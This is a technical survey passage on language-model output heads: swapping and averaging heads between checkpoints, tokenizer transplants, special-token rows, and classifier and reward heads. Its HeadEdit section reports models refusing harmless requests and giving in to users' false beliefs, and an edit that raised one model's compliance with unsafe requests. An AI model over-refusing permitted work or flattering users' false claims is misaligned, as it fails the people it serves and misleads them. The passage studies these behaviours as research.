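Swapping the head doesn't change B's hidden states for a given text. They change only after the model generates a different token.

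Suppose the length of a token's row in the output head times the length of the hidden state is 50, and swapping heads changes that row by a vector 1% as long as the row. The token's logit then changes by at most 0.5. If that vector pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the logit would typically change by only about 0.008.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each training step pulls the output head's row for the correct token towards the current hidden state and pushes the other rows away from it. A fine-tuned head should therefore differ from its ancestor mainly along hidden-state directions that were common in the fine-tuning data, rather than at random. This suggests that a swap has more effect on text resembling that data than on other text.

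### The final normalisation and tied embeddings

The final normalisation belongs with the head. In most current models, it divides the hidden state by its root mean square, which gives x̂, and then multiplies each component by a learned number called the gain, g. The gain can be folded into the head:

$$W\,(g\odot\hat x) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat x$$

Suppose one component has a gain of 2 and a head weight of 0.5 in model A, and a gain of 1 and a head weight of 1 in model B. Both models multiply that component by 1 in total. If a developer copies A's head into B without A's gain, the product falls to 0.5.

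Copying the gain as well takes only a few thousand extra numbers. Copying it probably matters little when the checkpoints are closely related. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared trained variants of Qwen3-14B and found that about 98% of all weights had changed, but only 55% of those in normalisation layers had.

With tied embeddings, replacing the head also replaces the token table, so B's layers receive different input and the equation for the swap no longer holds. Storing the two matrices separately avoids this but makes the model larger. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B both have tied embeddings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the extra matrix would have 151,936 rows and 1,536 columns, or 233 million weights, about 15% of the model.

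### A two-token example

Suppose a model A has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a final hidden state of (2, 1). The model's output head has the row (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", so the scores are 2 and 1, and the model answers "yes".

Model B computes the same function in rotated coordinates. Its layers rotate the hidden state by 90 degrees to (−1, 2). Its head is rotated by the same angle, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the scores are again 2 and 1. The table gives the scores for every combination of layers and head.

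| Layers | Head | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | −1 | 2 |
| A | B | 1 | −2 |
| B | B | 2 | 1 |

Both original models answer "yes", but putting A's head on B's layers changes the answer to "no". Putting B's head on A's layers keeps the answer "yes", but the gap grows from 1 to 3 and the model becomes far too confident.

He and colleagues split the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints into three parts, where w is the token's row in the head and Δ marks a change:

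$$\Delta\ell = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The score for "yes" is the same in A and B because three changes cancel out. The layers contribute −3, the head contributes −1, and the two changing together contribute +4. A head swap includes only the head's −1. If the layers and heads of two models have changed in coordination, a swap loses that coordination.

Averaging also produces these mismatched combinations. If the merged model has the average of the two heads and its hidden state is the average of the parents' hidden states, the logits are

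$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2}=\frac14\big(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B+W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A\big)$$

The last two terms are the logits of the two head swaps, and they make up half of the total. In the example, the average scores are 1 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The merged model gives the right answer because the errors of the two swaps partly cancel. A merged model that works therefore does not show that either swap would work alone.

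The formula is only approximate for real models, because averaging the weights of many layers does not exactly average their hidden states. The 90-degree rotation is also an extreme case. Fine-tuning leaves most units in the roles they had in the base model, so when two models share a base, the head of one should match the layers of the other much better than in the rotation example.

### How much fine-tuning changes the head

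*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared pretrained models with their Instruct versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the 339 parameter tensors were identical, both small bias vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 were identical. The output head is one of these tensors, so it changed in both models.

The study measured how much the layers changed, but not the heads, which may have changed by more or less. In six of eight model families, the layers changed by less than 5% of the size of the original weights. The change was 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 11% to 16% for the Llama 3.2 models.

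*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used singular value decomposition to find the 30 strongest directions in each output head and listed the tokens that score highest along each one. For Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same in the pretrained and Instruct versions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, some lists that consisted of punctuation and brackets in the pretrained model contained Turkish, Korean and English words in the Instruct model.

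The Gemma result suggests that exchanging the two heads would have almost no effect, and that instruction training changed the model's behavior through the layers. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because Qwen's strongest directions, apart from the first, are nearly equal in strength, and a small change to a matrix can thoroughly mix such directions. The lists could therefore look very different even if most logits had barely changed. Both models also have tied embeddings, so some of the changes may serve the input rather than the output.

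*How and Why LLMs Generalize* also found that the largest change to any weight in the head was slightly greater after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on reasoning examples. The paper takes this as support for the view that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the largest change to a single weight does not show how much the logits changed.

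A swapped head's output also depends on the hidden states it receives. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the pretrained and Instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their hidden states had a similar structure at every depth on ordinary web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. A developer who tests a swapped head only on web text could therefore miss a mismatch that appears in conversations.

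### Heads on hidden states from other checkpoints

In the closest direct experiment, He et al. exchanged heads between checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They kept the hidden state from one checkpoint and calculated the logits with another checkpoint's head. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the final checkpoint's head was applied to the same hidden state, it scored the correct "are" higher.

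The early hidden state already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early head did not use this to produce the right answer. The researchers found the same delay in larger tests on Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, where a simple classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own head expressed it. No head from an intermediate checkpoint expressed it either. In small models trained with different learning rates for the head alone, a higher rate closed the gap sooner.

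A head from another checkpoint can therefore improve an answer or make it worse. But these results come from a period when the head was changing unusually fast. In the Pythia models, it reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, long before anyone would train an Instruct or Thinking version. The tests also compared only two candidate tokens, so another token might have scored higher than both.

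O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, tested a more severe mismatch. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model, and CLIP's image model as classifiers, then attached the fine-tuned classifier heads to the unmodified models. These heads score a fixed list of categories instead of vocabulary tokens. The table gives accuracy for some of the tests.

| Model | Test | Categories | Fine-tuned head on unmodified model | Fine-tuned model |
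|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Banking77 (customer requests) | 77 | 1.7 | 92.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 33.7 | 88.7 |
| CLIP | SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 24.3 | 96.4 |
| CLIP | RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 45 | 73.6 | 92.3 |
| CLIP | SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 65.3 | 74.5 |

RoBERTa did no better than guessing on these two tests, while CLIP kept most of its accuracy on the last two. Nearly all of RoBERTa's skill depended on changes to the layers, so copying the head transferred none of it.

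The unmodified RoBERTa already had some of the necessary information. O'Brien and colleagues fitted a linear map, which they call a task matrix, from the unmodified model's hidden states at an earlier layer to the fine-tuned model's final hidden states. Applying this map before the fine-tuned head raised accuracy on Banking77 to 83.2%. The map was fitted to the task's training examples, so it may also have learned part of the task.

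In another test, CLIP's layers were trained while a random classifier head was kept fixed. The trained model scored 94.0% on RESISC45, compared with 14.3% for the unmodified model with the same head. This shows that training can fit the layers closely to a particular head, even a random one.

Results with these classifier heads understate how well swaps between language models work. The classifier heads were new matrices made for one task, whereas the heads of a pretrained model and its Instruct version come from the same matrix, which was used throughout pretraining.

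The preprint *Capability Is Not in the Weights* goes further and claims that a head works only with the feed-forward parts it was trained with. Its author built a 458-million-parameter language model and tried 17 ways of projecting feed-forward weights from other models into it. Every version did worse than the original model, according to the author's summary on a Hugging Face forum.

This is weak evidence about head swaps because it comes from one author and the experiment replaced feed-forward weights, not the head. Those weights affect all later layers, so the failures could have arisen anywhere in the network. The failures may only show that unrelated models are hard to align, as other studies have found.

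### Measuring the change in predictions

To measure the effect of a new head, a tester can run both heads on the same hidden states. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both give the highest score to the same token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

P is the original distribution and Q is the new one. The divergence, measured here in bits, is zero if P and Q are identical and grows when Q gives low probability to tokens that were likely under P.

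In the two-token example, model B's own head gives "yes" a probability of 73%. With A's head, that probability falls to 5%, and the divergence is 2.4 bits. If a head instead raised the score for "yes" from 2 to 2.1, the probability would be 75% and the divergence only about 0.001 bits.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used both measures on heads they had rebuilt from a limited set of shared directions. They wanted to explain predictions, but the test also shows what happens when a model runs with an imperfect copy of its head. "Variance kept" in the table is the share of the variation among the original head's rows that the copy reproduced.

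| Model | Variance kept | Top-token agreement | Median KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 90% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% | 75% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, smaller set | 71% | 62% | 1.94 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, larger set | 83% | 33% | 6.37 |

For Gemma-4-E2B, a copy closer to the original head gave much worse predictions than a more distant one. The distance between heads therefore does not reliably predict their effect on the logits. An error in a row does not change the logits if it is at right angles to the hidden states, but a smaller error in a direction that many hidden states share can repeatedly change the top token.

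The rebuilt heads are probably much further from the originals than a close relative's head would be. Keeping 86% of the variance leaves an error about 37% as long as the rows after subtracting the average row, whereas the layers in most of the pretrained and Instruct pairs above differed by less than 5%. The rebuilt heads had an advantage, though, because He and colleagues trained them partly to preserve the top token's logit.

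Errors were most common where the model had been unsure. In a further test on 10,000 pieces of web text per model, rebuilt heads for two or more Qwen3.5 models kept the original top token in 82% to 84% of cases. Agreement was 97% to 100% where that token had led by at least 2 logits.

Many of the changed tokens may be harmless, such as one synonym replacing another. But a model also chooses its next step at uncertain positions. Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026) argue in *DARTS* that small errors at these positions can change the chosen token and then affect the rest of the answer.

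Their study concerns whole-model merges, which change the hidden states as well as the head. They merged instruction, mathematics and programming versions of Llama-2-7B and compared the final hidden states with those of each parent. The differences grew as the text went on, and were often two to three times as large after the first 100 tokens as in the first 50, because each position takes in information from earlier ones. Swapping only the head does not cause this drift on a fixed text, but once the new head changes a token, the hidden states can start to diverge in the same way.

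Sharma and colleagues trained small corrections that bring the merged model's final hidden states closer to a parent's. They applied two of these to the same task-arithmetic merge (λ = 0.7). The correction for instruction following removed 51% of the difference in hidden states, and a judge model preferred the merged model's answers 59.2% of the time, up from 49.3%. The correction for mathematics removed 14% of the difference, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 46.2% to 42.9%.

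Hidden states closer to a parent's therefore do not always give better answers. One possible reason is that the merged head still differs from the parent's head, so even perfectly restored hidden states would not restore the parent's logits.

### Exchanging embeddings during training

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, put an Instruct model's matrices into its pretrained relative, but only as a temporary step. They wanted to teach an Instruct model the contents of new documents without harming its ability to follow instructions. The method has three steps:

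1. Replace the pretrained model's token table with the Instruct model's, along with the output head if it is a separate matrix.
2. Train a small LoRA correction for the layers of this mixed model on the documents and some questions about them.
3. Add the correction, scaled by a coefficient, to the Instruct model.

The scores show only whether the exchange led to a more useful correction, not how well the mixed model worked, because the finished model has the Instruct model's own token table and head. The results table gives the percentage of questions about a technical manual that the model answered correctly, with and without the exchange.

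| Model | Question only: exchanged | Question only: not exchanged | With retrieved passages: exchanged | With retrieved passages: not exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.8 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 46.4 |

Only the 13.6-point gain for Qwen is clearly larger than the uncertainty of about two points in each score. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the input and output matrices. Qwen3-0.6B has tied embeddings, so its gain could come from either or both.

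Bhushan and colleagues then exchanged only the 50 rows that differed most between the two Mistral models. With retrieved passages, the score was 87.2, about the same as with the full exchange. Exchanging all the other rows instead gave 83.4. The differences are small, but they suggest the important changes were concentrated in a few tokens, probably including the markers that instruction training adds for conversation turns.

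The training succeeded with an Instruct model's matrices on a pretrained model's layers, so either the mixed model was not badly broken or the LoRA correction repaired it. *Shadow-FT* (2025) also trains a pretrained model and adds the resulting weight changes to its Instruct version, and reports better results than training the Instruct model directly. Both methods depend on the two models using their hidden states in much the same way, and a successful head swap would need the same.

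### How far the head alone can change behaviour

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, changed only the last step of a model to reduce over-refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's false claims. Their method does not use another model's head:

1. Collect prompts that each have a desirable and an undesirable answer, run both answers through the model, and subtract the final hidden states.
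2. Find the few directions, V, along which these differences vary most.
3. While the model writes, rescale the part of the hidden state that lies along V, at selected positions.

The new logits are

$$z' = W\,(I-\alpha VV^{\top})\,h$$

where α sets the strength of the edit. The middle factor can belong to either neighbour, so editing the hidden state in this way is the same as editing the head. In the two-token example, let V be the first coordinate and α = 1. The edit turns the hidden state (2, 1) into (0, 1), so the scores become 0 and 1, and the answer flips. Setting the head's first column to zero has exactly the same effect.

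The next table shows the results for three models, along with results for LoRA-DPO, which trains small corrections on the same pairs of answers. The over-refusal columns give the percentage of harmless requests the model answered, and the sycophancy columns give the percentage of cases in which it did not adopt the user's false belief.

| Model | Harmless answered: original | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO | False belief resisted: original | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO |
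|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 72.2 | 67.9 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.8 | 93.1 | 99.5 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 62.8 |

Editing only the readout can therefore change both behaviours noticeably, though training usually changed them more. HeadEdit reduced over-refusal without a general loss of refusal. The original models complied with 29.5%, 27.3% and 31.8% of unsafe requests, and the paper's overall accuracy scores imply that HeadEdit changed these rates by at most about one percentage point.

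The result was less safe when He and colleagues applied the same edit to the version of Qwen already trained with LoRA-DPO. The share of harmless requests it answered rose only from 67.9% to 71.0%, while its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 25.0% to 38.6%. An edit that suits one checkpoint can thus weaken refusal in a closely related one.

Reasoning scores mostly stayed close to the original model's. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, four of six scores for Qwen3-4B were within 1.1% of the unmodified model's. The edit against sycophancy lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.2% and raised it on GPQA-Diamond by 3.8%.

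Which directions were edited mattered more than the size of the edit. When the researchers edited random directions, keeping the overall size of the logit changes the same, the models behaved almost as before. HeadEdit finds its directions from examples of the target behaviour. The difference between two models' heads contains whatever their training changed, so swapping heads is unlikely to have such a targeted effect.

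### Likely effects on reasoning and refusal

Studies that transplant parts between models sometimes exclude the output head. *Beyond Learning* (2026), for example, a study of replacing individual layers, lists output heads among the "non-transferable components" and does not test them. The following expectations are therefore inferences.

Copying an Instruct model's head into a pretrained or Thinking model is unlikely to make it refuse reliably. Gemma-2-2B apparently learned to follow instructions with almost no change to its head, so copying that head would transfer little. In model families where the head changed more, the swap could affect the first token of a reply. This might turn a slight preference for complying into a refusal, or the reverse, but it would not overturn a strong preference.

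Swapping output heads between Instruct and Thinking models risks disrupting the markers that open and close the reasoning. Only the Thinking model learned to write these markers in nearly every answer, so its head may score them higher than the Instruct head does. With an Instruct head, a Thinking model might close its reasoning late or leave out the closing marker, as some interpolated models do.

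Long reasoning also gives small errors more chances to matter. If a new head changed the top token at one position in 1,000, a 200-token reply would usually be unaffected, while a 15,000-token solution would contain about 15 changed choices. Many of these would be harmless, but a test with short replies could miss a drop in performance on hard problems.

The model's confidence could change even if every answer stayed the same. If all the rows of the new head were 1.5 times as long, the scores of 2 and 1 in the example would become 3 and 1.5. The model would still answer "yes", but with a probability of 82% instead of 73%. A developer could correct this with temperature scaling.

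Developers could test these expectations without any further training. Swapping output heads among three related checkpoints gives six mixed models, whose scores can be compared with those of the three originals.

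## Changing the vocabulary, special tokens or type of head

Each row of an output head corresponds to one token, so swapping or averaging heads only makes sense if their rows correspond to the same tokens in the same order. Row 5,000 might stand for "river" in one head and "ing" in another, and the average of the two rows would represent neither. A merging program may not report an error if the heads have the same shape but different tokens.

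### Filling in missing rows

A developer can match rows by token instead of by position and average the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain. This doesn't cover tokens that only one parent has.

Cutting the extra rows makes the matrices the same size. This is harmless for padding rows, which no token uses. But if a real token's row is cut, the model can't take that token as input or produce it, and the tokenizer has to split the text into shorter tokens. If the extra rows belong to chat markers that one parent added, the merged model can no longer produce the marker that ends a reply.

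Copying a row from the other parent keeps the token, but the row is only useful if both models use the same coordinates for their hidden states, which is mostly true of models with a common ancestor but not of unrelated models. A developer can also copy the row of a similar token in the same model. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) reports that this failed with Llama 2 7B when new tokens received the rows of byte tokens with similar bit patterns. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on Japanese instructions, the model produced nothing meaningful, possibly because the byte tokens' rows had received very little training before they were copied.

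The simplest form of averaging uses the rows of the pieces that spelled the token before. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites two studies in which this did about as well as other starting values. But it has a weakness in the output head. If "walking" starts as the mean of "walk" and "ing", its logit is

$$w_{\text{walking}}\cdot h=\tfrac12\,(w_{\text{walk}}\cdot h+w_{\text{ing}}\cdot h)$$

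An average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, so a model that always picks the top token would keep writing "walk" and then "ing". It would not use the new token until further training changed that token's row.

Developers usually use such averages as a starting point for training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes how LFM2-8B-A1B's vocabulary was expanded this way from 65,000 tokens to about 125,000, and how the new rows were then trained. The model has tied embeddings, so each average set a token's input and output rows at once. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) notes that the output head is particularly sensitive to its starting values.

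### Transplanting a tokenizer without training

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, try to fill the missing rows well enough to avoid that training. Their method gives one model the tokenizer of another, the donor:

1. For tokens in both vocabularies, keep the receiving model's own rows.
2. For each missing token, take its row in the donor and find the shared token whose donor row matches it best.
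3. Subtract the part that this token explains, find the best match for the remainder, and recalculate all the coefficients. Repeat until the mix contains k tokens. The researchers recommend 64.
4. Mix the receiving model's rows for the same tokens with the same coefficients.

In symbols, with A as the set of chosen tokens:

$$e_t^{\text{donor}}\approx\sum_{j\in A}\alpha_j\,e_j^{\text{donor}},\qquad e_t^{\text{new}}=\sum_{j\in A}\alpha_j\,e_j^{\text{receiving}}$$

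Suppose the receiving model lacks the token "vet", whose donor row is (0.6, 0.5). The donor's rows for "doctor" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method first picks "doctor" with a coefficient of 0.6, which leaves (0, 0.5), and then "dog" with a coefficient of 0.5. If the receiving model's rows are (0, 1, 1) for "doctor" and (1, 0, 1) for "dog", the new row for "vet" is 0.6 × (0, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.6, 1.1). The two models' rows can have different lengths because only the coefficients carry over.

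This would work perfectly if the receiving model's rows were a rotated copy of the donor's and the mix matched the donor row exactly. Goddard and Fernandes Neto cite evidence that separately trained models nearly meet the first condition, but they don't prove that it always holds. The mixes they print are partly sensible. With eight tokens, the mix for the Chinese word meaning "expert" consists mainly of "experts", "expert" and the Chinese words for "teacher" and "director". The mix for the word meaning "fluorine" includes "fluoride" and "lithium", but also the fragments "aa" and "ann".

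The table compares the method with two simple alternatives, which give every missing token either the average of all the receiving model's rows or a row of zeros.

| Receiving model | New tokenizer | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Average row | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3 | MMLU | 64.5 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| | | GSM8K | 55.9 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | Qwen2.5 | MMLU | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
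| | | GSM8K | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral NeMo | MMLU | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| | | GSM8K | 82.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 |

Matching pursuit was clearly the best of the three methods for Mistral NeMo, which shares only 54% of its vocabulary with Llama 3. For the small Llama model, which shares 86% of its vocabulary with Qwen, the three methods performed about the same. The paper says matching pursuit outperformed all the simpler methods in that case too, but the differences were tiny and appeared only in reading comprehension and text prediction. English tests mostly use shared tokens, and all three methods leave the rows for those tokens unchanged, so these tests are a poor measure of the quality of the new rows.

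XNLI, a test of inference in 15 languages, depends more on the new rows. The transplanted Llama scored 34.3 on it, down from 40.9 before the transplant and close to the 33.3 expected from guessing. FOCUS, an older method that mixes shared tokens according to their similarity, reached 35.8. But it lowered Llama's MMLU score to 27.0, and Mistral NeMo with FOCUS predicted none of the final words in LAMBADA correctly. FOCUS was designed as a starting point for training, and after training on two billion tokens of English text, Llama's MMLU score with FOCUS rose to 34.4.

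### Why arithmetic suffers

GSM8K scores fell by about three quarters in the first two transplants but by only 5.6% in the third. Goddard and Fernandes Neto attribute the difference to how the tokenizers split numbers. Mistral NeMo and Qwen split 1234 into four digits, while Llama 3 splits it into "123" and "4" and has 1,110 number tokens. The two tokenizers split numbers the same way only in the third transplant. In the first two, the models often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones.

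They suggest that mixing other tokens' rows does not preserve the structure that arithmetic depends on. This fits the result for Mistral NeMo, whose row for "123" had to be approximated. It doesn't explain the loss in Llama, whose vocabulary already contains the ten digits that Qwen's tokenizer uses, so none of its number rows needed approximation. Llama had been trained to process "123" as one token and now received three. This change alone was probably enough to disrupt its arithmetic, which would also explain why all three filling methods gave the same score.

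A developer can check for this risk beforehand by running both tokenizers on a few long numbers. Some abilities can still decline even when the splits match. Qwen's score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, fell from 56.4 to 44.2 in the third transplant. The paper reports that further training helps GSM8K scores recover, but its table of results after that training omits GSM8K.

### Cutting a vocabulary to a third

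In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used matching pursuit to build Portuguese models from Qwen3. They replaced Qwen's 151,000-token vocabulary with a 49,000-token one made for Portuguese, which removed about 68% of the weights in the token table. They then trained each model on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese text. The table shows scores at each stage for the largest and smallest models.

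| Test | 4B: original | 4B: new vocabulary | 4B: after training | 0.6B: original | 0.6B: new vocabulary | 0.6B: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME (last word of a passage) | 57.9 | 23.8 | 61.1 | 46.0 | 20.5 | 58.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 60.4 | 33.1 | 62.5 | 41.8 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| ENEM (university entrance exam) | 77.6 | 36.0 | 77.5 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 55.1 |
| OAB (bar exam) | 55.6 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 40.5 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
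| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 87.9 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.6 | 58.9 | 65.4 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.7 |

Both models' CALAME scores fell by more than half after the change, while most of their multiple-choice scores fell much less. To predict a missing word, the model has to give a high score to a token whose row may be an approximation. A multiple-choice question may only require it to compare a few answer letters, which both vocabularies probably contain. A developer who tested a transplant only on multiple-choice questions could therefore miss serious damage to the model's writing.

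The 4B model's ENEM score is an exception. It fell by 42 points, to below the score of the transplanted 0.6B model, although the 4B model's score on the similar bar exam fell by only seven points. A problem with the answer format or an error in the table would explain this better than a loss of knowledge.

Training restored word prediction but not all of the models' other abilities. The 4B model remained about four points below the original on Belebele and three on MMLU. The 0.6B model lost another five points on Belebele during training, so the vocabulary change is not the only cause of its lower final score. Corrêa and colleagues trained on Portuguese text alone, which may have displaced other abilities. Training the 4B model used less than 0.13% of the computation used in pretraining, but still required 50 billion tokens and 1,223 kilowatt-hours.

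### Markers that end a turn or a thinking section

Chat models also use special tokens that people do not normally type. One ends the model's turn, others open and close its reasoning, and another opens a tool call, which is a request to run an outside program. The surrounding software uses these tokens, for example, to stop the model at the end of its turn and to show the user only what follows the reasoning.

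Many models contain special tokens with untrained rows, according to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Developers usually include these tokens on purpose, so that they can fine-tune a model later without changing its tokenizer. A pretrained model may therefore have a row for the end-of-turn marker without having learned to use it.

Averaging such a row with a trained one can keep a model from stopping. Suppose an answer is complete, and the Instruct model's row gives the end-of-turn marker a logit of 12, while the best ordinary token has 10. If the pretrained model's row gives the marker only 2 for the same hidden state, an equal average gives 7, and the model keeps writing. Even with 80% weight on the Instruct row, the marker only ties with the ordinary token.

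Untrained rows can also be hard to tell apart. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that the rows for 99 unused tokens in Gemma 3 models were more alike than those for 100 ordinary tokens. This is probably because unused tokens are never the correct next token, so training pushes all their rows away from the same hidden states. If the rows for two markers are almost identical, their logits are too, and the model cannot choose reliably between them. In a fine-tuning experiment on symbolic reasoning, the model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens, but only about 500 with letters and adjectives.

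Bad starting values for special tokens can disrupt training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose markers for turns, thinking and tool calls kept random rows in the token table throughout pretraining. The smaller model learned to use the markers without trouble. In the larger one, the mismatch between these rows and those of ordinary tokens caused sudden jumps in the size of the updates and left parts of the network inactive. Its developers set each marker's row to the average of the rows for the pieces that spell it, then trained only the token table and output head for 100 steps. This gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls.

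When the layers have not changed much, a developer can restore the special tokens by copying their rows from the original model. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) describes a method that adds new tokens to a chat model and trains it further on plain text in another language. To recover chat ability, the method then copies the special tokens' rows in both the token table and the output head from the original chat model.

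A merged model can also write the wrong marker. In the answer that Wu and colleagues print from their λ = 0.4 merge of the Instruct and Thinking models, the deliberation ends with the marker that opens a tool call. Software could therefore mistake the reply that follows for a request to run a program.

The paper does not establish the cause, and one printed answer does not show how often this happens. Averaging may have weakened the row for the end-of-thinking marker, which the Instruct model does not use in its answers. Or the merged layers may produce a hidden state that does not clearly favor either marker. A developer could test this by storing the output head separately from the token table and giving it the Thinking model's rows for the two markers. If the model then produced the correct marker, the averaged rows would be the likely cause. If not, the cause would probably be the merged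 layers.

### Retraining only the token table and head

Output heads can be trained as well as copied. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) comes close to testing whether training the head alone can teach a model to reason. Shao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Instruct models on 1,000 examples of detailed reasoning and varied which parts could change. The smallest trainable set was the token table, the output head and the normalisation layers. A second set added the matrix that combines the results of each layer's attention heads.

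| Model | Parts trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | None | 83.6 | 16.7 | 48.5 |
| | Token table, head, normalisation | 75.6 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| | The same and attention output | 89.0 | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| | All | 90.6 | 36.7 | 59.1 |
| 14B | None | 81.0 | 13.3 | 44.9 |
| | Token table, head, normalisation | 72.2 | 13.3 | 41.4 |
| | The same and attention output | 84.8 | 26.6 | 48.5 |
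| | All | 87.2 | 26.6 | 53.0 |

Training the smallest set lowered MATH-500 by eight to nine points and GPQA-Diamond by about four. The 32B model's gain on AIME was one problem out of 30. The models may have learned to imitate the wording of long reasoning while their layers still could not carry it out.

The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the head, because the token table and normalisation changed too. Shao and Wu also report that fine-tuning failed when they left the token table and head fixed, so these parts may need to adapt even though they cannot supply the reasoning. The result makes it less likely that a Thinking model's head would transfer reasoning to another model. The head in this experiment could adapt to the layers feeding it, which a swapped head cannot do.

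### New heads for classification

A classifier's head has one row per category, and developers usually initialise it with random values. Jin, Ren and colleagues tested merging such classifiers in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022). They fine-tuned five copies of a model to recognise emotions in different kinds of text, then averaged the copies' weights.

Merging five RoBERTa models gave a score of 21.3 when their heads had started from the same random values and 0.0 when they had not. The layers below the heads had started from the same weights in both cases, so the difference came from the heads. Heads with different random starts use different directions in the hidden state for the same category, and the average of those directions may not match any of the models.

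Jin and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a method called RegMean, which chooses each merged matrix so that its outputs stay close to the parents' outputs on their own data. For parent matrices Wᵢ with inputs Xᵢ, the solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_iW_i$$

This raised the score from 0.0 to 32.6 for heads with different starting points. The method requires summary statistics of each layer's inputs, which many public models do not come with.

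T5, which kept its pretrained language head, scored 39.5 with plain averaging, compared with 34.2 for its best single parent. This suggests that keeping the pretrained head gives the parents a shared set of directions. But T5 also differs from RoBERTa in architecture, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the head. When the models had learned different tasks, Jin and colleagues did not merge the heads, because their categories differed, a smaller version of the mismatch between models with different vocabularies.

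### Reward heads

Developers use reward models to score answers when training other models. *RRC* (2026) divides reward models into discriminative ones, which turn the final hidden state h into a number, and generative ones, which write a judgement as text. To turn a chat model into a discriminative reward model, a developer replaces the whole output head with a single row w, so the model outputs the score w · h and can no longer generate text.

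The new row usually starts from random values, and training can fit the layers to this arbitrary direction before the row has become useful. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that this can distort what the layers learned earlier and make the model less accurate on unfamiliar data. Its solution is to keep the language head beside the reward head and train with a combined loss:

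$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

The second term keeps the hidden states usable for generating text. Without that term, restoring the old language head later would attach it to layers that had changed since it was removed.

The old head can also provide the score itself. For *RLBFF* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer yes or no when asked whether a response meets a given principle. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels out:

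$$r=\ln P(\text{yes})-\ln P(\text{no})=(w_{\text{yes}}-w_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

This is mathematically a single-row head too, but its row starts out as the difference between two trained rows and not as random numbers.

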